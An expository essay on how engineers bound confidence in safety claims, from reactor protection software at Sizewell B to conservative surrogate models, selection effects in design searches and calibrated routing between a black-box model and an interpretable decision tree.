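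Assessments of reactor protection software use probabilities because software has no strength that a safety factor could multiply. A steel bar that holds 50 kN will also hold 49, and a thicker bar will hold more. A program with a design fault works correctly until it receives an input that triggers the fault, and it fails every time it receives that input. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions that its designers had not planned for.

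Mechanical engineers can allow for the faults of a model by designing for extra stress. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, object that nobody may be able to define stress for software. The British reactor Sizewell B runs four copies of its program in parallel, which protects it against broken hardware but not against software faults, because all four copies contain the same ones.

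Engineers instead claim a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails to act on a randomly chosen occasion when the plant needs it. Although the program itself doesn't behave randomly, they use a probability because they don't know which situations will arise or which of them would trigger a fault.

### The claim for Sizewell B

When an instrument at Sizewell B shows that a temperature or the neutron level has passed its limit, the protection system drops control rods into the reactor to stop the chain reaction and operates pumps and valves to keep the fuel cool. The system's two parts together had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands.

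Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains where such a number comes from. Regulators typically want fewer than one release of radioactive material in a million years, and some faults, such as a loss of water to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. Welbourne puts the lowest believable chance of failure for a single system at about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, even if it has duplicate parts, because one human error in design or manufacture can disable all of them. The designers therefore used two different systems. According to Hansard (1989), a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones.

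The designers first wanted a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the primary system and 1 in 1,000 for the secondary. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product, 1 in 10 million. The evidence for the software came from the quality of its development, analysis of the code and testing. Welbourne reports that the work took about 250 person-years for some 100,000 lines of code.

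Littlewood (2007) recounts in *Limits to Dependability Assurance* that the regulators were still not confident enough in 1 in 10,000 but would accept 1 in 1,000. The reactor received its licence after assessors judged the secondary system to be ten times better than they had thought, which restored the product to 1 in 10 million.

Littlewood describes the assessors' reasoning as informal. They had some confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, so they claimed only 1 in 1,000 and treated that as certain. In effect, they kept a tenfold margin to cover doubt about the safety argument. Nobody calculated whether ten was enough. Littlewood, who considers these regulators honest and extremely competent, asks how they account for the remaining doubt, such as the 10 percent left when a regulator is 90 percent confident in a claim.

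### What tests without failures can show

Testing is the most direct evidence about a failure probability. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. The same arithmetic gives the 59 experiments that criticality analysts need for their 95 percent limit, since 3/59 is about 5 percent.

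For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,600 tests, and 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000. One test of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes, so these two sets of tests would run for 16 and 160 days. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10 million would take about 440 years of testing.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real demands, in the right proportions, and that the engineers judge every result correctly. At Sizewell B, some experts wanted a statistical programme of this kind. They expected it to give more confidence in the claim of 1 in 1,000, not to support a stronger claim. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield found no objective principle for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary.

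Some industries need far lower failure rates than a reactor does. Critical systems in airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another *s* hours is then *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. This observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

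An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Success on earlier projects gives the belief only limited support. On similar assumptions, a development method that has succeeded in all of *n* projects has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next, so eight successes out of eight give only 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests, proofs and past experience can justify a somewhat stronger reliability claim, but one that is still well short of one failure in a billion hours.

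Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), reply that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the test results is correct. They also deny having set a universal limit, though readers had often attributed to them a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They hold that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence about it.

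### Adding the doubt to the claim

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out what the assessors' factor of ten would have to achieve. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure on demand is below *y*, and will say nothing more. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. In the worst of them, the failure probability is just *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails on every demand if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

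(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If the plant needs 1 in 1,000 and the expert claims 1 in 10,000, the doubt *x* can be no more than about 0.0009. The expert must be 99.91 percent confident. Stronger claims hardly relax this requirement:

| Claimed failure probability, *y* | Confidence needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
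| 0 (the system never fails) | 99.90% |

A margin in the claimed probability of failure therefore can't make up for low confidence. An expert who is 99 percent sure that the probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000 can support a claim of only about 1 in 100, because the 1 percent doubt accounts for nearly all of the total failure probability. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take more than 99.999 percent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think few experts would express such confidence and nobody would believe those who did.

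The bound is so strict because it assumes that if the claim is wrong, the system always fails. If the expert could be sure that the claim of 1 in 10,000 was wrong by no more than a factor of 100, the worst possible failure probability would be 1 in 100, and 91 percent confidence in the claim would be enough to support 1 in 1,000. Limiting how wrong the claim can be helps much more than strengthening the claim, but Bloomfield and colleagues, who mention this option, warn that such a limit is harder to defend.

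### When the argument is likelier to fail than the system

A year later, philosophers and scientists at Oxford applied similar reasoning to global catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

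P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were, the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Bloomfield and colleagues' bound is the same formula with the probability of failure set to 1 whenever the claim is wrong.

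At Sizewell B, the figure of 1 in 10 million depends on the two systems failing independently. If there were one chance in a thousand that this assumption is wrong and the secondary system would fail whenever the primary did, the total probability of failure would be 1.1 in a million, 11 times the target. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a billion would barely change that total. Yet Littlewood and Strigini report that a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, required one in a billion from its protection system.

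Ord and colleagues support their estimate of one in a thousand with records of scientific error. One statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These records show that mistakes are common, but they are weaker evidence about P(not *A*) because many mistakes leave a paper's conclusion unchanged.

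The remaining term, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is even harder to estimate. A system can be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that if a proof about a program turned out to be wrong, the program's true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. A reactor engineer can assume the worst and still get a usable answer by collecting more evidence, but the same assumption would rule out almost any experiment with a conceivable path to catastrophe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability that a black hole would destroy the Earth below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flaw meant certain disaster, the chance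 of losing the planet would be about one in a thousand. Hardly anyone would believe or accept that figure, so someone has to judge how likely the disaster would be without the argument.

Ord and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. They agree for ordinary probabilities, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The second is that some doubt always remains, so no argument could be good enough. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

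That reply depends heavily on the arguments being independent. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Arguments may well share blind spots in the same way. In a simplified model, Littlewood even found cases where adding a second favourable argument lowered confidence in the claim.

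### Replacing the worst case with tests

Later researchers tried to make the bound less severe without asking experts for beliefs they don't have. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped start the approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. Analysts take the few beliefs an expert will state, consider every prior distribution that fits them, update each one with test results, and report the worst outcome.

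A few tests make a large difference. Suppose the expert is 99 percent sure of 1 in 10,000, and the system then passes ten new tests. This rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 9 percent of the time, which would pass all ten tests with a probability of 0.38. This possibility adds about 0.01 × 0.38 × 0.09, or 0.00035, to the claimed 0.0001. The total is about 1 in 2,200, compared with 1 in 100 before the tests, so the expert's claim now supports 1 in 1,000.

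This calculation holds only if the expert's 99 percent doesn't already take the ten tests into account and the checking program would detect a failed test. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system is useless and the checking program would pass it anyway, no number of tests can bring the worst case below that figure.

In Littlewood's model, a long run of passed tests can even lower confidence in the software, because it may mean that the checking program is broken rather than that the software is good. For one set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure reduced confidence in a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from 99.6 to 66.8 percent. Littlewood is unsure how often this would happen in practice, but sees no easy way to rule it out.

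### How anyone could measure the confidence

All of these methods need a number for the expert's confidence, and there is little evidence that experts can supply one accurately. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to assess a safety system from a published case study. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but when the worse failure rates they considered possible were included, their average failure probability was about 1 in 100. The worst-case bound for the same 90 percent confidence is about 1 in 9. The experiment did not test whether the specialists were right.

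Checking a confidence of 99.91 percent against experience would take a record of about 3,300 comparable claims, all of them correct. By the 3/*n* rule, that many would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.09 percent of such claims are wrong. Nobody has such a record, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers didn't even collect data on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

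Some engineers therefore reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini say that practitioners they respect consider such numbers infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the critics also have to show that their preferred practices make accidents rare enough, which is itself a claim about probability. They count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation reveals few grounds for confidence.

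This answer is a convincing defence of the calculation, but it doesn't supply the missing number. The bound is most useful for showing that an argument is too weak. An assessor who admits to a 1 percent doubt, and can't limit how bad the system would be if the doubt were justified, has no basis for claiming 1 in 1,000, however large the margin in the calculated figure.

Other proposals rely less on a single number. A British study group proposed that engineers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", parallel to the legal duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted this principle by 2007. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a safety argument by checking its logic, estimating probabilities, having people argue against it, and examining the risks that remain.

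## Conservative surrogates for engineering simulations

Engineers who replace a slow simulation with a fast surrogate can build a record of the surrogate's errors by running the simulation again and comparing the results, then choose a margin based on those errors. Assessors of reactor software had almost no such record of how often their claims turned out to be wrong.

Engineers use surrogates for speed. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a search for car designs that reduce leg injuries to pedestrians. Each run assesses thousands of candidates. The full simulation takes hours per candidate, while the surrogate takes milliseconds. At three hours each, 5,000 full simulations would take one computer about 20 months.

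Most methods for fitting surrogates aim for an unbiased prediction, which *Conservative Predictions Using Surrogate Modeling*, by Picheny, Kim and colleagues, describes as one with a 50 percent chance of being above the true value. An ordinary surrogate that predicts the peak stress in a part therefore errs on the unsafe side, by underestimating the stress, for about half of designs. The "true value" here is the simulation's result, not the stress in the real part.

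### A margin from left-out simulations

Viana (2009), in *Conservative Prediction via Safety Margin*, written with Picheny and Haftka, proposes choosing the margin by cross-validation, which reuses the simulations that the engineer has already paid for. Suppose an engineer has simulated ten versions of a bracket. The engineer leaves one out, fits the surrogate to the other nine, and subtracts its prediction for the missing bracket from the simulated stress. Doing this for each bracket in turn gives ten errors, here invented and sorted, in megapascals (MPa):

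−9, −7, −4, −3, −1, +1, +2, +4, +6, +11.

A positive error is unsafe because the stress is higher than predicted. The errors average zero, and five of the ten are unsafe. Adding 4 MPa to every prediction would have made eight of them safe, and adding 6 MPa would have made nine safe. The engineer chooses what share of predictions should be safe, reads off the corresponding margin, refits the surrogate to all ten brackets, and adds the margin to each new prediction.

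Adding a margin makes the predictions less accurate. The root-mean-square (RMS) error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, rises from 5.8 MPa without a margin to 8.3 MPa with a margin of 6 MPa, and to 12.4 MPa with a margin of 11 MPa. Designers who rely on the raised predictions will make some brackets heavier than necessary.

A margin that makes nine out of ten predictions safe will also be safe for less than 90 percent of new designs on average. If an eleventh bracket comes from the same source as the others, its error is about equally likely to take any rank among the eleven. The chance that it is no larger than +6 is then 9/11, or 82 percent. A 90 percent target requires the full 11 MPa, and a 95 percent target requires at least 19 known errors. With 19, the target is met only on average. Criticality analysts use 59 experiments because they want to be 95 percent confident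 of meeting it.

The pedestrian study uses conformal prediction, which takes account of this ranking. The method sets the width of the margin from errors on designs kept out of the fitting, and doesn't assume that those errors follow a particular distribution. It does assume that the new design is "exchangeable" with the ones kept out, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one.

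### How much accuracy the margin costs

Viana tested cross-validation on two algebraic formulas, using ten kinds of surrogate, and then on the design of a cryogenic tank. Cross-validation worked well for choosing both the margin and the surrogate that lost the least accuracy at a given level of safety.

Picheny and Haftka had already measured the loss of accuracy with other colleagues in 2008. Their first test used the Branin-Hoo function, a two-input formula often used to test search methods, with values from about 0 to 300. They fitted surrogates to 17 points, compared the predictions with the formula's values at 1,024 others, and repeated this 1,000 times with new points. For a polynomial surrogate, making 95 percent of predictions safe doubled the RMS error.

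The second test used a torque arm, a car part with seven adjustable dimensions. The surrogates, fitted to 300 finite-element simulations, predicted the peak stress in 1,000 other designs. Reaching 95 percent safety raised the RMS error by 80 percent. The error grew fairly slowly up to about 90 percent safety and much faster beyond that.

Picheny and colleagues also compared margins with safety factors. On the Branin-Hoo function, the margin was much more efficient. A factor of 1.1 adds 30 to a prediction of 300 but only 1 to a prediction of 10, although the surrogate's errors are no larger where the values are high. A factor is suitable only if the errors grow with the prediction. For the torque arm, the surrogates predicted the logarithm of the stress, so adding a constant margin to the prediction multiplies the stress by a factor.

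A safety factor can make most predictions safe but barely reduce the worst errors. For the torque arm, multiplying the polynomial's predictions by about 1.09 raises the RMS error by 80 percent. That factor was enough for about 95 percent of the designs. In the worst underestimate, however, the actual stress was 1.64 times the prediction, so even the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft would have been too small.

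### Larger margins where data are sparse

A constant margin is the same whether a design closely resembles a simulated one or is far from all of them. A kriging surrogate allows the margin to vary. It predicts a value from the simulated designs, giving more weight to those nearby, and estimates a standard error that grows with distance from them. Suppose the standard error is 2 MPa for a familiar bracket and 8 MPa for an unusual one. A margin of 1.5 standard errors is then 3 MPa for the first and 12 MPa for the second. The 12 MPa margin would cover an error of 11 MPa in the unusual bracket, but a constant margin of 6 MPa would not.

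Engineers disagree about how much this helps. Choi, Lee and two colleagues found in *Conservative Surrogate Model Using Weighted Kriging Variance for Sampling-Based RBDO* (2013) that a constant margin led to overly conservative designs, while their varying margin did not. They adjust kriging's error estimate with a weight that depends on how well the statistical model fits, which also makes the margin fluctuate less from place to place.

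On the Branin-Hoo function, by contrast, Picheny and colleagues found that with kriging, a constant margin lost less accuracy than a varying one for the same share of safe predictions. But the varying margin reduced the largest unsafe errors more, and on the torque arm it did so without losing more accuracy. The spacing of the data may explain part of the disagreement. Picheny and colleagues spread their points evenly, and they suggest that a varying margin might do better with clustered points.

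The varying margin remains small between two neighbouring designs even if the stress jumps between them, because kriging's standard error depends on where the simulated designs lie and not on the values found there. The standard error can also be wrong overall. When Picheny and colleagues aimed for 97 percent safe predictions with kriging on the Branin-Hoo function, some sets of 17 points gave as little as 70 percent.

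Another approach builds caution into the fit. Picheny and colleagues forced a polynomial to lie on or above all 17 known points, but only 85 percent of its predictions elsewhere were safe. *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method* (2024) raises the training values step by step until the probability of a safe prediction is high enough, and warns that too large a shift takes the surrogate far from the real limit. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* applies the idea to braking distances, with certification in mind. Its neural network is designed to overestimate the distance given by a slower reference model.

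Jakeman, Kouri and Huerta, in *Surrogate Modeling for Efficiently, Accurately and Conservatively Estimating Measures of Risk*, constrain the fit so that the surrogate never gives a lower risk than the training data do, where risk might be the probability of failure or the average of the worst outcomes. They prove that the bias this adds shrinks as fast as the surrogate's error, so running more simulations reduces both. If, by chance, none of the simulated loads was severe, the training data may understate the risk, and the constraint can't stop the surrogate from doing the same.

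### How a search defeats the margin

All these margins suit a design chosen independently of the surrogate's errors. An optimiser, however, picks the design with the best prediction, which may be best because the design is good or because the surrogate's error favours it. The exact analysis can then show that the chosen design violates a limit, a problem that Viana (2011) lists among the field's standard difficulties in *Multiple surrogates for prediction and optimization (my PhD dissertation)*.

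In an extreme case, every candidate bracket has a true peak stress of 100 MPa. The surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MPa. Adding a margin of 8.2 MPa to each prediction makes 95 percent of them safe. The optimiser selects the bracket with the lowest predicted stress.

| Designs compared | Average underestimate for the chosen design | Chance that 8.2 MPa is too little |
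|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 MPa | 5% |
| 10 | 7.7 MPa | 40% |
| 100 | 12.5 MPa | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 16.2 MPa | almost 100% |

With 1,000 candidates, the winner has a predicted stress of about 84 MPa, or 92 MPa with the margin. If the limit is 95 MPa, the engineer approves a bracket whose actual stress is 100 MPa. The surrogate is no worse than before, and 95 percent of its predictions are still safe, but the search has selected a bracket from the other 5 percent.

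The effect is weaker in practice because real candidates differ in their true stresses. If those stresses have a standard deviation of 20 MPa, the best of 1,000 predictions usually belongs to a good design. The average underestimate falls to about 4 MPa, but the margin is still too small about 19 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this inflation the "selection tax". If the errors average zero and large ones are at least as rare as on a normal curve, they prove that the tax is on average no more than

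2*σ*√(ln *N*),

where *σ* measures the spread of the errors and *N* is the number of candidates. For the brackets the limit is 26 MPa, and going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it only to 37. Errors with longer tails can cost much more. The torque arm polynomial's worst underestimate was more than eight times its RMS error, and a wide search could well pick such a design.

The engineer could enlarge the margin to allow for the search. In the extreme case, a margin of 19.4 MPa would be enough in 95 percent of searches through 1,000 designs. But that figure depends on the far tail of a normal distribution that the engineer has only assumed. Estimating it from held-out errors alone would take nearly 20,000 simulations, far more than the 1,000 that the surrogate was meant to replace.

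### Checking the chosen design

Running the original simulation only on the design the surrogate ranks best takes much less computation. One run shows that the design's stress is 100 MPa, not the 84 MPa the surrogate predicted. The engineer adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate, and repeats the search until a design passes. The pedestrian study also runs the full simulation on selected candidates, and uses its 95 percent intervals to find those close to a safety limit.

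Ma and Zhao turn this practice into a rule: a surrogate can be used to propose any design, but only results from the original count as evidence that a design is good. They prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste evaluations but can't invalidate the conclusion. In one test, they chose settings for a machine-learning model, with actual training runs as the original. A surrogate-guided search checked in this way reached the target quality after 94 training runs, compared with 204 for random search. When they trusted a biased surrogate without checking, it predicted a score of 0.43, but the chosen settings scored 0.34.

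Checking a design with the simulation itself removes only the surrogate's error. A search guided by a simulation also tends to favour designs whose performance the simulation overestimates, so the margin between the simulation and the real part needs to allow for this bias as well.

### Trust that belongs to one use

When a company uses the same surrogate for many searches, checking a random sample of candidates can reveal little about how often the selected candidates will perform worse than predicted. Ma and Zhao show this with two linear surrogates built the same way. In random checks, the surrogates overrated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of candidates by more than the tolerance. When each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the first surrogate's pick was never overrated by that much, and the second's always was.

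Margins set from held-out errors have the same weakness. Ma and Zhao used 120 evaluations to set a margin that should have failed at most 20 percent of the time. It was reliable for random candidates, but in the worst of 16 set-ups it failed for 99 percent of the chosen ones. The guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't apply to a chosen candidate because it isn't exchangeable with the random ones.

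They recommend auditing the search itself. The auditor draws a fresh set of candidates, uses the surrogate to pick one, checks only that one with the original simulation, and repeats. With the same 120 evaluations, the guarantees from this audit failed at most 15 percent of the time in every set-up. About 300 rounds without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, by the 3/*n* rule used for testing reactor software. The audit isn't worthwhile for a single design, since the engineer can check that design directly. In one of Ma and Zhao's tasks, the savings over drawing candidates at random made up for the audit and training after about four designs.

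A surrogate that passes gets a "licence", which covers one trained model and one source of candidates. The licence lapses if someone retrains the model or if the candidates or the objective drift. A surrogate fitted by a conservative method still needs a licence. When the same conservative method was used to fit two surrogates, the guarantees held for one but failed for the other in 30 percent of searches through 100 candidates.

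A surrogate may still work after its licence lapses. When Ma and Zhao gradually shifted the source of candidates towards weaker ones, their mathematical guarantee became useless after a shift of 3 percent, but the measured failure rate stayed within the permitted 20 percent until the shift reached about 20 percent. An engineer usually can't measure the shift, so the only way to know whether the surrogate still works is another audit. In their tests, renewing the licence took 120 evaluations, the same number as the first licence. They also prove that the surrogate's own predictions can't replace those evaluations, because the predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

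### A surrogate inside a running simulation

Checking the winning design works when a search ends with one design. But some surrogates replace a part of a simulation that runs at every step, so their output becomes their next input. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) describes a simulation of a collapsing star in which neural networks replace the calculation of how neutrinos exchange energy with matter. A run "survives" until the program's checks detect a physically impossible state.

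They compared broad networks, trained on 128 cells across the whole star, with narrow ones trained on only the two densest cells. On the same held-out data, the error in the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) was 0.023 for the broad networks and 0.150 for the narrow ones. Yet the narrow networks lasted longer, with a median of 75 steps against 21 over five training runs of each type, so choosing by held-out error would have selected the type that failed sooner.

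Across 14 networks, larger held-out errors went with longer survival (rank correlation +0.73). This correlation came from the difference between the two types of network, so it is not evidence that inaccurate networks are more stable. When Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for type, it fell to −0.04, and held-out error was no use for ranking the networks. In one pair of nearly identical networks, the errors differed by 3 percent, but one network survived 56 steps and the other 397.

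The held-out data came from states that the exact calculation had produced, but simulations driven by the networks soon left those states. In one run, the states were 73 times as far from the real data as the real data points were from one another. A margin based on held-out errors therefore applies to states that the simulation has left. Small differences in arithmetic also mattered, since the same network passed 2,000 steps in one implementation and stopped at step 293 in another, although the two agreed to about 15 decimal places on each call. This supports Ma and Zhao's view that an audit applies to the exact system that engineers will use.

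One remedy is a gate that sends unfamiliar states back to the exact calculation. (For surrogates that handle separate cases, *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) offers guarantees on the share of bad substitutions.) In the star simulation, the gate prevented crashes but sent 97 to almost 100 percent of cells back to the exact calculation. Including the time taken by the gate, the simulation ran 4 to 6 percent slower than it would have without a surrogate.

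Avoiding crashes did not make the result accurate either. In one run of 6,000 steps, the network handled only 0.12 percent of the cells. The central density stayed within 0.2 percent of the correct value for about 600 steps, then drifted steadily until it was 19.9 percent too low. The drift averaged less than 0.004 percent per step. A margin 100 times that size would look generous in a single-step test, but the accumulated error would have reached it within about 100 steps after the drift began.

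## Deciding when an interpretable surrogate may be used

A gate that sends difficult cases back to the original, like the one in the star simulation, works best when the cases are separate, because an error in one can't carry over into the next. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) puts such a gate in front of two models that predict a number. One is an accurate black box, and the other is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The gate chooses between them using only the input, before either has run. Comparing their answers first would mean running the black box every time, so using the tree would save no computation.

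### What counts as a violation

Write *y* for the true value, *f*(*x*) for the black box's prediction and *g*(*x*) for the tree's. The degradation is the extra error from using the tree:

*d* = |*y* − *g*(*x*)| − |*y* − *f*(*x*)|.

If the true value is 80 and the black box predicts 78 while the tree predicts 77, their errors are 2 and 3, so the degradation is 1.

The user chooses three numbers. The tolerance, τ, is the largest acceptable degradation, and any larger degradation is a violation. The permitted violation rate, α, is the largest acceptable share of violations among inputs the gate routes to the tree. The third, δ, is the accepted chance that the calibration data are misleading, so 1 − δ is the confidence. With τ = 1, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the user wants to be 90 percent confident that at most 20 percent of routed inputs are violations, where the tree is more than one unit worse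 than the black box.

Low degradation does not imply high fidelity. If the true value is 80, the black box predicts 75 and the tree predicts 85, the degradation is zero because both are off by 5, yet the models disagree by 10. If they instead predict 60 and 59, the substitution is safe at a tolerance of 1, but the tree is off by 21. The tolerance therefore limits the error added by switching models, not the black box's own errors. Uddin and colleagues note that their method would also work with disagreement between the models as the criterion, which would make it a test of fidelity.

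### Calibrating the gate

The gate is a logistic regression, a simple formula that scores each input from 0 to 1 by how likely the substitution is to be safe. Inputs that score at or above a threshold go to the tree. To choose the threshold, Uddin and colleagues run both models on a calibration set, a group of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. They then count the violations above each possible threshold.

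The observed share of violations can be too low by luck, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is used instead. This is the highest true rate at which there would be a 10 percent chance of seeing the observed number of violations or fewer. For 10 violations in 100 routed examples it is 15.0 percent, and for 20 in 100 it is 26.1 percent. With no violations in 300 examples, the bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.10, which is 0.76 percent. The 3/*n* rule for reactor software comes from the same calculation at 95 percent confidence, and at 90 percent the rule would be 2.3/*n*.

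In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) show why the bound matters. They had language models judge which of two summaries people would prefer, but only when the models were confident enough, and aimed for 90 percent agreement with people. When they set GPT-4's confidence threshold from the observed agreement in 500 calibration examples, GPT-4 met the target in 47.5 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. A method that used the upper bound, and tried cheaper models before GPT-4, met it in 90.8 percent of splits.

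Like conformal prediction, the method has a distribution-free guarantee, meaning that it assumes no particular distribution. The guarantee holds even if the gate is poor, though a poor gate routes fewer inputs. It requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which is true if both are drawn independently from the same source.

### Thirty-five datasets

Each of the 35 datasets in the main experiment lists 2,000 configurations for training a neural network, and the models predict the accuracy the network will reach. The black box is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,500 decision trees. The surrogate is a single tree between 2 and 15 levels deep. A two-level tree has at most four outcomes, but a 15-level tree can have hundreds, which makes it hard to call interpretable.

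The table gives the results for a permitted violation rate of 20 percent. A negative tolerance means that the tree must beat the black box by that amount.

| Tolerance τ | Safe inputs | Datasets where the gate routed anything | Inputs routed, average of all 35 | Violations where it routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 13% | 0 | 0% | – |
| −1.0 | 16% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 0 | 43% | 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 14 | 24% | 15% |
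| 1.0 | 74% | 23 | 45% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 28 | 66% | 12% |

The average coverage combines two very different groups of datasets. At a tolerance of 0.5, the gate routed no inputs in 21 datasets and about 61 percent of inputs in the other 14.

The gate routes nothing when it can't separate safe inputs from unsafe ones well enough. At a tolerance of −1, only 160 of every 1,000 inputs are safe. A gate that routes 80 of those may let through at most 20 of the 840 unsafe ones, or violations will exceed 20 percent. It therefore has to accept safe inputs at 21 times the rate of unsafe ones. If π is the share of safe inputs, the required ratio is

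(1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

At a tolerance of 2, the ratio is 0.88. A value below 1 means the tree could handle every input and still meet the target, at least in a dataset with the average share of safe inputs.

The gate is weak at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones. At tolerances of zero and above, it scores a random safe input higher than a random unsafe one only 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the coverage therefore probably comes from datasets where the tree is nearly as good as the forest almost everywhere. On those datasets, the calibration mainly certifies the tree as a whole, and the gate adds little.

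Coverage was similar with other black boxes. At a tolerance of 1, the gate routed 42 percent of inputs with XGBoost, another tree-based method, and 47 percent with a neural network.

Uddin and colleagues also tried predicting the degradation itself and adding a margin based on held-out errors. This exceeded the permitted 20 percent in 56 percent of the cases where it routed anything, and a more flexible predictor raised that to 72 percent. Because the rule routes the inputs with the lowest predictions, it defeats the margin just as an optimiser does.

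### Why the target was missed more often than 10 percent

With α at 0.2, the gate routed any inputs in only 66 of the 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance. The violation rate in the test data exceeded 20 percent in 8 of those 66 combinations (12 percent). With α at 0.1, it exceeded 10 percent in 7 of 34 combinations (21 percent). Uddin and colleagues attribute the higher figure to strict thresholds that leave few calibration examples. Some of these cases may also be due to chance, because the test data had at most 300 inputs per dataset.

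*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) gives another reason. The 10 percent limit, δ, counts every refusal to route as a success. If a method routes something with probability *P*, it can be wrong in up to δ/*P* of the cases it routes. For α = 0.1, *P* is about 34/210, or 16 percent, so the guarantee would allow a failure rate of up to 62 percent among routed cases. In one of Balaji's simulations, a standard method issued a certificate in 0.4 percent of trials, and 69 percent of those certificates were wrong, though most of the wrong ones missed the target only slightly.

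The proof also has a gap. The program starts with the threshold that routes the most inputs and moves to stricter ones until one passes, so each failure leads to another test and another chance to pass by luck. Uddin and colleagues argue that this needs no correction because the order is fixed in advance. But the rule they rely on, as stated in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), also requires the search to stop at the first threshold that fails.

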